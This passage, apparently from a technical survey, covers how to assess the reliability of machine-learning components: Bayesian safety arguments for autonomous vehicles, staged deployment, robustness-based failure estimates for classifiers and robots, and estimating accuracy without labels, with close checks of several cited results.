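One admissible prior that gives a value below the reported figure is enough to show that the figure is not a lower bound. Even if the failure probability had a lower limit as high as $\varepsilon$, the same prior would give only 0.856 after 1,000 winter scenarios, which is still below the reported figure.

By the proved formula, 1,000 winter scenarios are equivalent to about 163 summer ones, so the reported figure of 120 is conservative. However, that figure is inconsistent with the reported confidences, because raising confidence from 0.844 to 0.899 would take about 550 summer scenarios at the rate at which failure-free tests normally raise the odds. To reach 95% confidence, the vehicle needs about 1,730 summer scenarios without the winter record and 1,570 with it. The winter record can never replace more than about 260 summer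 scenarios.

The table also contradicts the reported finding that more winter evidence helps until its effect levels off. Confidence in the summer claim falls twice, and Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) explain both falls in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*. The first winter success rules out the second row of the prior, in which the vehicle always fails in winter but is good in summer. That row had supported the summer claim, so confidence drops and takes about 380 winter scenarios to recover. Much later, the record is so long that even a vehicle with a failure probability of 0.0001 would probably have failed. The best explanation is then the third row, in which the vehicle never fails in winter but is inadequate in summer, so confidence falls again.

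Their remedy is a stronger condition called unconditional improvement: whatever the old failure probability turns out to be, the new one is no worse with probability $\varphi$. An engineer can defend this when, for example, the change consists of adding an independent safety monitor. As the old record grows without limit, the lowest confidence then approaches

$$\frac{\varphi(1-\varepsilon)^{n_B}}{\varphi(1-\varepsilon)^{n_B} + (1-\varphi)(1-b)^{n_B}}$$

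For the vehicle with 200 summer scenarios, this limit is 0.915. However, the 2022 theorem covers only the limit, and the condition would not make the reported figures for shorter records valid. One prior that satisfies both the stronger condition and the original constraints gives 0.827 with no winter scenarios and 0.875 with 1,000. This prior assigns 72% to both failure probabilities being 0.0001, 8% to 0.0001 in winter and just above 0.001 in summer, 8% to the reverse, and 12% to both being just above 0.001, with summer slightly worse in a sixth of those cases.

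### Fewer adverse scenarios, more failures

The value of $\varphi$ needs support of its own. In the winter and summer example, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues justify $\varphi = 0.9$ by the share of adverse scenarios, such as those with rain or poor visibility, which falls from 14% in winter to 9% in summer. But a smaller share of adverse scenarios does not guarantee fewer failures. Suppose that the vehicle's main weakness is glare from a low sun, which the city's streets happen to produce mostly in summer:

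| Scenario | Share in winter | Share in summer | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, darkness or poor visibility | 14% | 9% | 0.0005 |
| Glare | 1% | 5% | 0.02 |
| All others | 85% | 86% | 0.0001 |

The overall failure probability more than triples, from 0.00036 in winter to 0.00113 in summer, and exceeds the target of 0.001. The analysts were right that rain and darkness are harder than ordinary driving and that summer has less of them. They would not have seen the problem even if they had counted glare as an adverse scenario, because the total share of adverse scenarios would still fall, from 15% to 14%. The driving record would probably not reveal it either, since the vehicle has a 56% chance of completing 1,000 winter scenarios and 200 summer ones without a failure.

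According to Salako and colleagues, the argument does work if each scenario type keeps its failure probability and the types that become more common are no more dangerous than those that become rarer, because the new conditions are then no worse. Their example is a test environment in which engineers deliberately overuse demands known to strain the hardware. If engineers know only which demands caused problems for earlier systems, they can show only that the expected failure probability is no higher, which is a different claim from $P(X_B \le X_A) = \varphi$.

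For a learned component, the ranking of scenarios has to come from its own test results, because a camera and a neural network may have trouble in different conditions than a human driver. In this example, a few hundred test images with glare would justify $\varphi$ better than weather statistics for the whole city. Past experience can also help, as it does with $\theta$. If 3 of 20 changes that engineers had judged harmless raised the failure rate, a $\varphi$ of 0.9 is too high.

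### Extending operation in stages

An operator can also limit how much depends on the evidence at any one time by starting on a small scale and using safe operation to justify each extension, as Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. Salako and Muhammad summarise the approach as using conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to give a lower bound on the probability of failure-free operation over a limited future period, called the confidence horizon.

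Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini used an earlier form of the argument in 2014 to explain how regulators certify aircraft. Flight tests may provide about 1,000 flights, while all aircraft of one type may make 100 million to a billion over their lifetime. The tests cannot support a strong prediction for so many flights, but they can support one for the first six months, when few aircraft are in service. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports a prediction for the next six months and a larger fleet.

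How long each stage can be depends on the prior. If the assessor is 90% sure that the software is free of faults, the chance of another failure-free period is at least 97.4% for a period as long as the record, 96.0% for one twice as long and 92.7% for one ten times as long. An operator that starts with 1,000 failure-free demands and doubles the record at every stage will pass a million after ten stages, and at the start of each stage the chance of completing it without failure is at least 97.4%.

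Each guarantee assumes that all earlier stages passed without failure. At the outset, the guaranteed probability of completing all ten stages is only 90.1%. Staging therefore does not change the chance that the system has a fault. It helps because few people are exposed while doubt is greatest, and because a failure stops the expansion early.

A learned component will have faults, which limits the length of a stage. If the assessor can claim only that the component's failure probability is probably at most 0.0001, the guaranteed chance of completing 1,000 demands without a failure cannot exceed 90.5%, no matter how long the component has run without failing. For a stronger guarantee, the operator needs shorter stages or a safety system that makes most of the component's errors harmless.

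In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) recommends backup arguments to reduce the risk at the start of operation. An assessor who is 90% confident that the failure probability is at most one in 10 million still starts with a worst-case average failure probability of 0.1. A simpler argument that the failure probability is at most 0.01, even if the first bound is wrong, reduces this average to 0.001. After about 100 failure-free demands, the backup argument no longer matters.

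All these predictions assume that the next stage has the same operational profile as the record so far. A growing fleet seldom meets this assumption, because it usually adds districts, roads and hours of operation. An operator that extends its area and its mileage together needs a no-worse-than argument as well, or a model that treats the conditions separately.

### Accident-free driving in a changing mix

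Popov (2025) argues for the second option in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*. A black-box model has one unknown, the probability of an accident per mile, and treats all miles alike. Popov's multivariate alternative resembles the two-stage Bayesian method in that both the share of miles in each operating condition and the accident probability in that condition are uncertain. Popov found that accident-free driving can raise the predicted accident probability above its value before the driving began, and above what a black-box model predicts, including one that uses CBI.

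For example, an assessor might expect one accident per million miles by day and ten per million at night, and think that 10% of miles will be at night. The expected overall rate is then 1.9 accidents per million miles. The cars drive 10,000 miles without an accident, but half of those miles are at night. If the assessor's prior opinion about the share of night driving carries as much weight as 1,000 miles of observation, the expected share rises to 46%. The accident-free night miles slightly lower the estimated night rate, but the overall rate still rises to 4.9 per million because the expected share of night driving is so much larger. A black-box model with the same starting rate uses only the fact that 10,000 miles passed without an accident, and lowers its estimate to 1.86 per million.

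The opposite mix creates false confidence. If the cars drive a million accident-free miles, all by day, the black-box estimate drops to 0.66 accidents per million miles. The model with separate conditions gives 1.45 for a service with 10% night driving, because the daytime miles don't change its estimate of the night accident rate.

CBI protects against an optimistic prior, and its guarantee holds if the observed miles are a fair sample of the miles the claim covers. Popov criticises this assumption without disputing the mathematics. Popov regards the similarity as difficult to justify and even harder to enforce, and the example of a fleet that keeps expanding supports this view. But the multivariate model gives up some protection in return, because the assessor has to state a complete prior for every condition, and the result depends heavily on that prior in conditions with few miles. *CUBICS*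 (2026) also uses a separate failure probability for each situation, to make better use of limited evidence about rare events.

An assessor who doesn't want to state those priors can use Bishop and Povyakalo's scale factor, which also transfers evidence by condition. In the glare example, glare is five times as common in summer as in winter, so 1,000 winter scenarios count as 200 summer ones, without needing $\varphi$. This requires glare to have its own class and the vehicle to handle it equally well in both seasons. If the analysts don't separate glare from the other scenarios, the same calculation gives 945 summer scenarios, although only ten of the winter ones involved glare.

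## Reliability models that combine the profile with local robustness

The methods so far record only whether the component failed on each test input. Testers of neural networks can learn more by altering an input slightly thousands of times and counting how often the answer is wrong. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) combined such counts with an operational profile, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. Dong and colleagues extended the model to images and robots.

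### Robustness to the correct answer

A classifier is locally robust around an input if its answer stays the same when the input changes a little. Researchers usually let each pixel change by at most a radius $\epsilon$. The altered versions form a region around the input called a norm ball. An input in the ball that gets a different answer from the one at the centre is an adversarial example, even if sensor noise rather than an attacker produced it.

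Formal verification tries to prove that a ball contains no adversarial examples at all. A reliability model needs the share of inputs in the ball that get a particular answer $y$:

$$R(\eta, y) = \int_{x \in \eta} I\{M(x) = y\}\,\mathrm{Op}(x \mid x \in \eta)\,dx$$

Here $\eta$ is the ball, $M(x)$ is the classifier's answer and $\mathrm{Op}(x \mid x \in \eta)$ is the operational profile within the ball. The failure probability in the ball equals $1 - R$ only if $y$ is the correct answer. A classifier that answers "dog" to every image is perfectly robust, as Zhao and colleagues point out, but it misclassifies every cat. Robustness to the correct answer is called astuteness.

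Much of the robustness literature measures whether a model keeps its answer when the input changes, rather than whether the answer is correct. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) defines robustness as the share of altered inputs for which the model keeps its original answer, so the "dog" classifier scores 100%. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested how well stability predicts correctness, using six mild changes such as a slight blur. On retinal scans, one network kept its answer for 93% of the altered versions, but only 62% of its answers were correct. Among answers given with at least 90% confidence, label stability was no better than chance at separating right from wrong.

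### Four steps from cells to a failure probability

Zhao and colleagues explain their model with the unit-square example from the discussion of density estimation. The example comes from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, a maker of trains and signalling, and its two classes of points could stand for red and green lights. The task is to train a classifier and then give an upper bound on the probability that it misclassifies the next point.

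1. **Split the input space into cells.** The smallest distance between two points with different labels is 0.004013, so the engineers choose square cells with sides of 0.004. This gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells, each too small to contain two points as far apart as that.
2. **Estimate each cell's probability in use.** As described earlier, the weight $\mathrm{Op}_i$ is the kernel density estimate at the cell's centre multiplied by the cell's area, and the bootstrap gives its variance.
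3. **Estimate each cell's misclassification rate.** The engineers decide on the correct label $y_i$ for the cell, draw $n$ random points from it and count the errors:

$$\hat{\lambda}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} I\{M(x_j) \ne y_i\}$$

4. **Add up the products.** The failure probability and its variance are

$$E[\lambda] = \sum_i E[\lambda_i]\,E[\mathrm{Op}_i]$$

$$V[\lambda] = \sum_i \left(E[\lambda_i]^2\,V[\mathrm{Op}_i] + E[\mathrm{Op}_i]^2\,V[\lambda_i] + V[\lambda_i]\,V[\mathrm{Op}_i]\right)$$

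A cell with a weight of 0.00003 and a misclassification rate of 0.2, for example, adds 6 in a million to the total. Treating the total as normally distributed gives an upper bound of $E[\lambda] + z\sqrt{V[\lambda]}$, with $z = 1.96$ for 97.5% confidence.

The third step needs a correct label for every cell. If a cell contains labelled data, the engineers use that label, but if the labels conflict, they set $\lambda_i = 1$ to be safe. Most cells contain no data, and for these the engineers use the label that the classifier itself gives to most of the random points.

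The full model, including the version for images, makes seven assumptions:

1. Inputs with different correct answers are at least a certain distance apart, and the data are sufficient to estimate that distance.
2. The dataset is a random sample from the operational profile.
3. All inputs in a cell smaller than that distance have the same correct answer.
4. In every cell, the classifier is more accurate than random guessing.
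5. The inputs within a cell are uniformly distributed.
6. The estimates of all the $\lambda_i$ and $\mathrm{Op}_i$ are independent.
7. For images, most of the uncertainty comes from assessing only a sample of regions, so errors in the weights and misclassification rates are negligible.

The minimum distance is hard to establish. Earlier work on several image datasets found that images with different labels were well separated, with a safe radius three to seven times larger than those robustness researchers normally use. But the smallest distance in a sample can only shrink as data accumulate, so an early estimate tends to be too large. If two classes touch, as they may in the unit square, there is no minimum distance. Dong and colleagues reply that engineers should keep updating the estimate and redraw the cells when it changes significantly.

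### An upper bound below the test error

Dong and colleagues report results for the Siemens example and two other sets of points:

| | Siemens example | Sparse data | Dense data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 0.0180 | 0.0800 | 0.0079 |
| Average misclassification rate over cells | 0.0030 | 0.0080 | 0.0047 |
| Estimated failure probability | 0.004891 | 0.008290 | 0.005249 |
| Printed variance | 0.000004 | 0.000014 | 0.000002 |
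| Printed 97.5% upper bound | 0.004899 | 0.008319 | 0.005252 |
| Bound recalculated from the printed variance | 0.0088 | 0.0156 | 0.0080 |

In the Siemens example, weighting by the profile raises the average from 0.0030 to 0.0049, because most errors occur near the boundary between the classes, where inputs are also common.

The printed bounds do not follow from the printed variances. A variance of 0.000004 means a standard deviation of 0.002, which would give a bound of 0.0088 for the Siemens example. The printed bound of 0.004899 results from using 0.000004 itself as the standard deviation, with the multiplier 1.96. The other two columns fit the same pattern after rounding, so the row appears to contain standard deviations. The values are also more plausible as standard deviations. If 500 cells along the boundary had misclassification rates near one half and the engineers drew 1,000 points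 from each, the sampling error in the total would be about 0.000006.

More seriously, all three printed bounds lie below the test error. If the test points come from the same distribution as the training points, the test error is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability. With 1,000 test points, an error of 0.018 means 18 mistakes. A classifier with a true failure probability of 0.0049 would make at least 18 mistakes in only about 4 of every million such tests.

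Dong and colleagues take the low average over cells as a sign that the classifier is robust. They also summarise their approach as "reliability = generalisability × robustness". They estimate that a classifier with a test accuracy of 98.2% is 99.5% reliable, but the formula limits its reliability to 98.2%, since robustness cannot exceed 100%.

### How majority voting can hide mistakes

The vote in empty cells can produce this kind of gap. Suppose the true boundary between the classes is the vertical line at 0.500 and the classifier's boundary is at 0.518. Suppose also that all inputs are equally likely and the strip between the two lines contains no labelled data. The classifier misclassifies every point in the strip, so its failure probability is 0.018, the same as the test error in the Siemens example.

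The strip covers four columns of cells and half of a fifth. In the four full columns, every random point gets the same wrong label. That label wins the vote and is counted as correct, so the estimated misclassification rate there is zero. In the fifth column, the classifier gives half the points one label and half the other, so the rate is 0.5. The estimated failure probability is 0.004 × 0.5 = 0.002, a ninth of the true value. With cells half as wide, the classifier's boundary would fall between two columns and the estimate would be zero.

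More generally, the vote sets the misclassification rate to 1 minus the share of the most common answer. That share is at least as large as the share of the correct answer, so voting can lower the estimate but never raise it. A dataset of 10,000 points would leave at least 84% of the 62,500 cells empty. The cells with training data do little to correct the bias, because the classifier was trained on those points and misclassifies only 0.05% of them.

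The density estimate may add to the gap, because smoothing can move weight away from the boundary. But it would account for the whole gap only if it understated the weight of the cells with errors by a factor of almost four.

Dong and colleagues concede that the vote rests on a strong assumption if the classifier does worse than random guessing in some regions of the input space. They suggest finding these regions with a new method or paying people to label more inputs. Such regions need not be unusual, because a slightly misplaced boundary creates one, as in the strip. With ten classes, beating random guessing doesn't guarantee that the vote picks the correct label. A classifier that gives the correct label to 20% of a cell and one wrong label to the other 80% beats the 10% expected from random guessing, yet the vote picks the wrong label and reports a misclassification rate of 20% instead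 of 80%.

A simpler version avoids the vote. The engineers draw a ball around each labelled test input, measure the misclassification rate inside it against the input's true label, and average the results. Zhao and colleagues call this version naive because it assumes the test set represents the operational profile and treats the size of the balls less rigorously. However, it would count the strip's mistakes, which the full model misses. Its precision depends on the number of test inputs, because testing a million altered copies of one image provides no information about a different scene. With 1,000 test inputs and no failures in their balls, the 95% upper bound on the average misclassification rate would still be about 0.003.

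### Sampling regions of image space

For images, the number of cells is far too large to assess them all. Zhao and colleagues first divided the short codes of an autoencoder into cells and assessed only the most probable ones. Dong and colleagues instead use the regions described earlier, one ball around each decoded image, with a weight $w_i$ from the density of its code. They pick $k$ balls at random and compute

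$$E[\lambda] = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\hat{\lambda}_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad V[\lambda] = \frac{1}{k-1}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\hat{\lambda}_i^2}{\sum_i w_i} - E[\lambda]^2\right)$$

Each ball takes its label from the original image, so no vote is needed. But the variance formula divides by $k-1$ as if all the balls had equal weight. If one of 1,000 balls has half the total weight, the effective sample size is about 4, and the formula makes the standard error roughly 16 times too small, provided the weights are unrelated to the misclassification rates.

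When errors are extremely rare within a ball, simple random sampling is too slow. Measuring a rate of one in a million to within 10% takes about 100 million samples. Dong and colleagues use adaptive multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare event in stages. The program scores each sample by how close the classifier is to a wrong answer and keeps the closest 10%. It copies these samples and moves the copies by small random steps, rejecting any step that takes a copy back below the cutoff score for that 10%. It repeats this until the samples reach actual errors. Each stage multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1, so six stages reach one in a million. In the ideal case, 10% precision takes about 32,000 samples, not counting the extra steps needed to spread out the copies.

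Zhao's guide lists several alternatives, including a variant called "last particle" and a sampler that follows the network's gradients, and notes that no benchmark existed for comparing them. Very small results need careful interpretation. Dong and colleagues report misclassification rates of $1.93 \times 10^{-22}$ for a ball around a handwritten digit and $1.92 \times 10^{-22}$ for one around a colour photograph, on two different networks. Both are almost exactly $e^{-50}$, which suggests the program stopped at a preset limit.

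The results for whole networks look odd compared with their test errors. Adversarial training means training on images that an attack algorithm has altered to cause errors.

| Network | Test error | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits), normal training | 0.0235 | 0.00047 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.0212 | 0.00018 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs), normal training | 0.0854 | 0.315 |
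| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.1628 | 0.097 |

The normally trained digit classifier has an estimated failure probability one-fiftieth of its test error. With equal weights, the average over the balls was above the test error, so the reduction comes entirely from the profile weights. Dong and colleagues conclude that the profile is very uneven. But MNIST is a benchmark with no deployment, and its weights come from code densities, which count common images twice, as explained earlier.

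The original 2021 version gave a figure of 0.0365, 77 times the later one, for a digit classifier with the same training and test errors. It assessed 170,000 cells, but MNIST has only 70,000 images, so at least 100,000 cells were empty. The method cannot yet support a numerical safety claim for images, because its result changes this much with how engineers construct the regions.

The CIFAR-10 results are more informative as a comparison. Adversarial training almost doubled the test error but cut the estimated failure probability by more than two thirds. Which network works better in deployment depends on whether the camera adds noise like that in the balls.

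### Underwater and ground vehicles

Dong and colleagues also applied the model to two robots that use the YOLOv3 object detector. The first is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment in a tank and has to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage. The second is a real ground vehicle that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. The paper shows the estimated failure probabilities only as curves, which stabilise as more balls are assessed.

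For the underwater vehicle, adversarial training lowered the estimate and also reduced the detector's mean average precision from 0.92 to 0.85. This score ranges from 0 to 1 and reflects both missed objects and false alarms. For the ground vehicle, it fell from 0.99 to 0.80, and for one-way signs from 0.99 to 0.52. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can make the detector less reliable overall, even if it becomes more robust.

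These case studies cover only part of what a detector does. To choose the radius for the underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues removed images with more than one label. Their reliability model assesses only whether the detector names an object correctly, but a detector can also miss the object, put it in the wrong place, report it too late or lose track of it. They leave location, timing and tracking to future work.

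A further test used CORONET, a decision tree that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients. The reliability model's estimate of the failure probability agreed with the estimate from 100,000 simple random samples, which supports the sampling and the arithmetic. But the model's estimate rose with the radius of the balls. The true failure probability depends only on the classifier and the profile, so the radius has to match the variation that occurs in practice.

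### Noise, dependence and natural variation

Uniform sampling within a ball changes every pixel independently, which real disturbances rarely do. The underwater vehicle's images have 196,608 pixel values, and the balls around them have a radius of 0.06, or about 15 brightness levels out of 255. Uniform noise of that size almost cancels out when averaged over a whole image, changing the mean brightness by only about 0.00008. If a lamp dimmed the image by 1% of the brightness range, the result would still lie inside the ball. But its mean brightness would be 128 standard deviations from what the sampling produces, so the sampling will never produce that image or anything like it.

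Dong and colleagues reply that inputs in a small cell probably differ only by noise that a uniform distribution can describe, but a safety case has to justify this for each application. They suggest replacing the uniform distribution with one that reflects lighting or other natural variation. Zhao's guide lists two estimators that can already do part of this by sampling rotations and shifts of the whole image, although engineers still have to find out how often each angle or shift occurs.

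Many natural changes, such as a lamp dimming by 20 brightness levels, move an image outside its original ball. This would not matter in the unit square, where another cell would cover the new point. The image version has balls only around images derived from the collected data, so it covers the dimmed scene only if someone collected a similar one. Kalita and Singh found that rotating photographs of landscapes and buildings by only 2 degrees moved them about 20 times as far in pixel space as mild noise did.

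Distance is also a poor guide to how much a change in an image affects a classifier. In the same experiments, JPEG compression moved CIFAR-10 images half as far as a slight increase in brightness did, but it changed 22% of the classifier's answers, compared with 3% for brightness. A profile that includes compression, rotation and lighting as condition classes would capture these changes better than larger balls, which might contain images with different correct answers.

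The independence assumption makes the upper bound too low. In the Siemens example, the kernel is about 50 cells wide, so an error in the estimated density shifts thousands of neighbouring cells in the same direction. If errors were identical within blocks of 50 × 50 cells and independent between blocks, the standard deviation would be up to 50 times larger. The upper bound would then rise from 0.0049 to about 0.0053, still far below the test error. Dependence between cells is therefore a smaller problem here than the vote.

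Dong and colleagues admit that independence is hard to justify and that they assume it mainly to keep the mathematics manageable. They note that other partition-based models also assume independence, and expect that a Bayesian version with a joint prior could relax the assumption.

### Operational adversarial examples

The cell model also shows which errors are worth fixing. If a classifier always fails in a cell with a weight of one in a billion, repairing that cell lowers the failure probability by one in a billion. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao and colleagues) cites IBM data from 1984 on the same problem in conventional software, where about a third of the bugs would take 5,000 years of ordinary use to appear.

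Operational adversarial examples are adversarial examples with a relatively high chance of occurring in use. A realistic picture of a camel would not qualify for a detector on Norwegian railways, because the detector is unlikely to encounter one. In the proposed procedure, developers estimate the profile, pick starting images that are both common and likely to cause errors, and search around them for realistic errors. They then retrain the network on the errors they found and estimate its reliability again, repeating the cycle until the result is good enough.

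The search looks for failures, so the share of failures among its test cases does not estimate the failure probability. The final assessment needs its own sample from the profile. It also cannot reuse images that the developers used for retraining, since the network may have learned those without improving elsewhere.

### Controllers, detectors and language models

The most direct successor, *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), deals with robots controlled by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error which action to take. It replaces the cells with small sets of starting states and the misclassification rate with the probability of a crash. The example is an underwater vehicle that steers itself into a docking cage.

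For each set of starting states, a program calculates a region that contains every position the vehicle could reach at each step. If the region never touches the cage or another obstacle, all starting states in the set are safe. If it touches one, the whole set counts as unsafe, even though the vehicle might not hit the obstacle. The profile then supplies the weight of each set, as in the cell model.

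This version has no labelling problem, because geometry determines what counts as a crash. Its errors also tend to overestimate the risk. Over 500 starting states, it gave a more pessimistic result than simulating individual journeys. Before the team improved the calculation, the regions grew so fast that almost every starting state appeared unsafe. The improvements also cut the average computing time in a test from 129 seconds to 7.

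The guarantee requires a complete model of the vehicle and the water around it, which few operators outside a laboratory have. It also applies only to the sets the program checked. The estimated distribution of starting positions stabilised as the team collected more positions in its tank, but starting positions at sea may follow a different distribution.

No comparable model for object detectors has appeared, although several newer methods address parts of the problem. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) looks for small changes that make a detector miss an object, misplace it, mislabel it or give an ambiguous answer. These include most of the failures that the cell model leaves out, but the search does not estimate how often they occur. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) counts errors object by object in systems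 that combine several detectors or cameras, to show how often they all fail on the same object.

Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, start from conditions instead of cells. They applied 17 kinds of degradation, such as blur, noise and simulated weather, to labelled images and measured how a person detector's recall and false alarms changed at every confidence threshold. They trained a second network to predict these curves from the detector's internal signals on a single unlabelled image. Its average error on the precision–recall curve was 0.054, compared with 0.128 for a prediction that did not use the image. Engineers could average these predictions over random frames from operation, but only for conditions similar to the degradations used in training.

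For language models, even defining a small change is difficult, since adding the word "not" can reverse the correct answer. According to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, a profile for such a system has to cover combinations of users' intents, languages, expertise and document types. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues cite the cell model, but their hierarchical model groups inputs by task. These groups are much larger than cells, so each can contain both easy and hard requests.

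## Estimating accuracy without labels

A fleet of vehicles records far more images than anyone can label. In other applications, the labels arrive late. A bank may find out only months after granting a loan whether the borrower defaults. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate accuracy in use from labelled test data, unlabelled inputs from deployment and the component's outputs. If this worked reliably, an operator could check a reliability claim every day at almost no cost.

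### Identical inputs, different error rates

Suppose a program reports pneumonia whenever a chest X-ray shows a shadow. A shadow appears in 90% of patients with pneumonia and in 10% of the others. In the test data, one patient in ten has pneumonia, so 18% of the X-rays show a shadow and the program misdiagnoses 10% of the patients. Some months later, 50% of the X-rays show a shadow. An epidemic may have caused label shift, or other doctors may have caused covariate shift by starting to refer patients because an earlier X-ray showed a shadow.

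| | Epidemic | Referrals |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays with a shadow | 50% | 50% |
| Patients with pneumonia | 50% | 26% |
| Program's error rate | 10% | 26% |

If the shadow is the only informative feature of the image, the unlabelled X-rays and the program's outputs look the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can determine which error rate is right.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that, even with unlimited data, an engineer can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible relation $P(y \mid x)$ between inputs and correct answers in deployment. Suppose there are two classes, and two different relations both fit the data. Wherever the relations differ, a classifier could give the answer that is less likely under the first than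 under the second. Its error rate would then be higher under the first relation, but the available data would be the same under both, so they could not determine its accuracy.

Every estimator therefore relies on an assumption about the shift, even if its designers never state it. An engineer who knows that the shift is purely covariate shift or purely label shift can reweight the test results. But any method that uses only the model's inputs and outputs can miss concept shift. For example, when American cardiologists lowered the threshold for high blood pressure, any such estimate would have stayed the same while the error rate rose.

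### A change in behaviour or a broken pipeline

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of a wrong assumption. Its example is a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. The paper scores the model by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted departures that were correct with the share of actual departures that the model found.

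They created two changes that both lower the recorded listening activity. In one, the data contained more subscribers who really listened less. In the other, the data join that matches subscribers to their listening records failed for a random half of the subscribers, and the pipeline recorded their activity as zero. The table shows how far three estimates were from the true F1 score, on average over 30 repetitions.

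| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A data join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Optimal transport pairs each new record with an old one so that the total difference between paired records is as small as possible, then gives each new record the label of its old one. Reweighting and optimal transport each work when their own assumption holds and do worse than no correction when it does not.

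A simplified case shows why. Suppose 10% of subscribers are inactive and 60% of those leave, while 5% of active subscribers leave, so 10.5% leave overall. After the join fails for half of the subscribers, 55% appear inactive. Reweighting assumes 60% of these will leave and predicts an overall rate of 35%. The true rate is still 10.5%, because nobody's behaviour has changed. Optimal transport keeps the old labels and correctly predicts 10.5%. But if 55% of subscribers were really inactive, 35% would leave, and optimal transport would still predict 10.5%.

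When both changes occurred together, assuming that the F1 score had not changed gave the closest estimate, probably because their effects on the score partly cancelled out. An operator who saw only that result might conclude that the model was unaffected.

The failed join is a pipeline change, like the wider-angle camera on the railway. An analyst cannot tell it from a change in the population using the recorded inputs alone, but can if the pipeline logs whether the join succeeded for each subscriber. Leest and colleagues use such logs to reproduce the fault in a copy of the labelled test data. They then run the model on that copy and weight the results using features that the fault did not affect.

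In tests with six kinds of simulated fault on 15 datasets, the method had the smallest error in most comparisons. For the subscription model with missing data, its estimate of the F1 score was off by 0.068, compared with 0.099 for reweighting and 0.112 for assuming no change. For a loan default model with missing data, assuming no change was slightly more accurate (off by 0.029 against 0.034).

In these experiments, the method had information that an operator may lack about which faults had occurred. In a simulated twelve-week deployment of the subscription model, the method also missed a sharp drop in week 8, when the share of departing subscribers nearly doubled. Leest and colleagues did not establish the cause. Labels for that model arrive after 37 days, so an operator who relied on the estimate would have learned of the drop more than five weeks late.

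### Confidence and disagreement

Most other methods start from the classifier's confidence in its chosen answer. A classifier is calibrated if it is right on 90% of the inputs to which it gives a confidence of 0.9, and likewise at every other level. Its average confidence then equals its accuracy, and computing that average requires no labels.

Neural networks are usually overconfident, so engineers calibrate them first. The common method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores $z_k$ by a number $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

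$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 lowers the confidence without changing any answer. Engineers choose $T$ on labelled test data, then average the confidence over the deployment inputs to estimate accuracy. The estimate is right if the calibration still holds on those inputs, which they cannot check without labels.

Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which requires less of the confidence values. It uses a score $s(x)$, such as the confidence itself, and works in two steps:

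1. On the $N$ labelled test inputs, find the threshold $t$ for which the share of inputs that score below $t$ equals the test error.
2. On the $M$ deployment inputs, report the share that score below $t$ as the estimated error rate:

$$\hat{\lambda}_{\text{use}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} I\{s(x_i) < t\}$$

If a classifier gets 80 of 1,000 test images wrong, the threshold $t$ is set so that 80 test images score below it. If 150 of 1,000 deployment images score below $t$, the estimated error rate is 15%. The threshold does not separate right answers from wrong ones, so perhaps only 50 of the 80 low-scoring test images were wrong and another 30 errors scored above $t$. The 30 correct answers below $t$ offset the 30 errors above it, and the estimate is accurate in deployment only if the two counts are equal there too. If 50 of the 150 low-scoring deployment images are correct but 120 errors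 score above $t$, the true error rate is 22%.

A third approach is to train two models on the same data with different random starting points and use how often they disagree in operation as an estimate of their error rate. With two classes, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If each has an error rate $e$ and both are wrong on a share $s$ of the inputs, they disagree on $2(e-s)$. This equals $e$ only if they share half of their errors. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of the test inputs and both are wrong on 5%, so they disagree on 10%. In snow, each is wrong on 30% and both are wrong on 25%. The error rate has tripled, but they still disagree on 10%.

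Garg and colleagues compared these methods on many image and text datasets. The table shows the average gap between each method's estimate and the true accuracy, in percentage points. They first calibrated all the classifiers on test data, and ATC used a score based on all the class probabilities.

| Shift | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
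| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 with blur, noise and similar damage | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Animals, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Animals, new kinds | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

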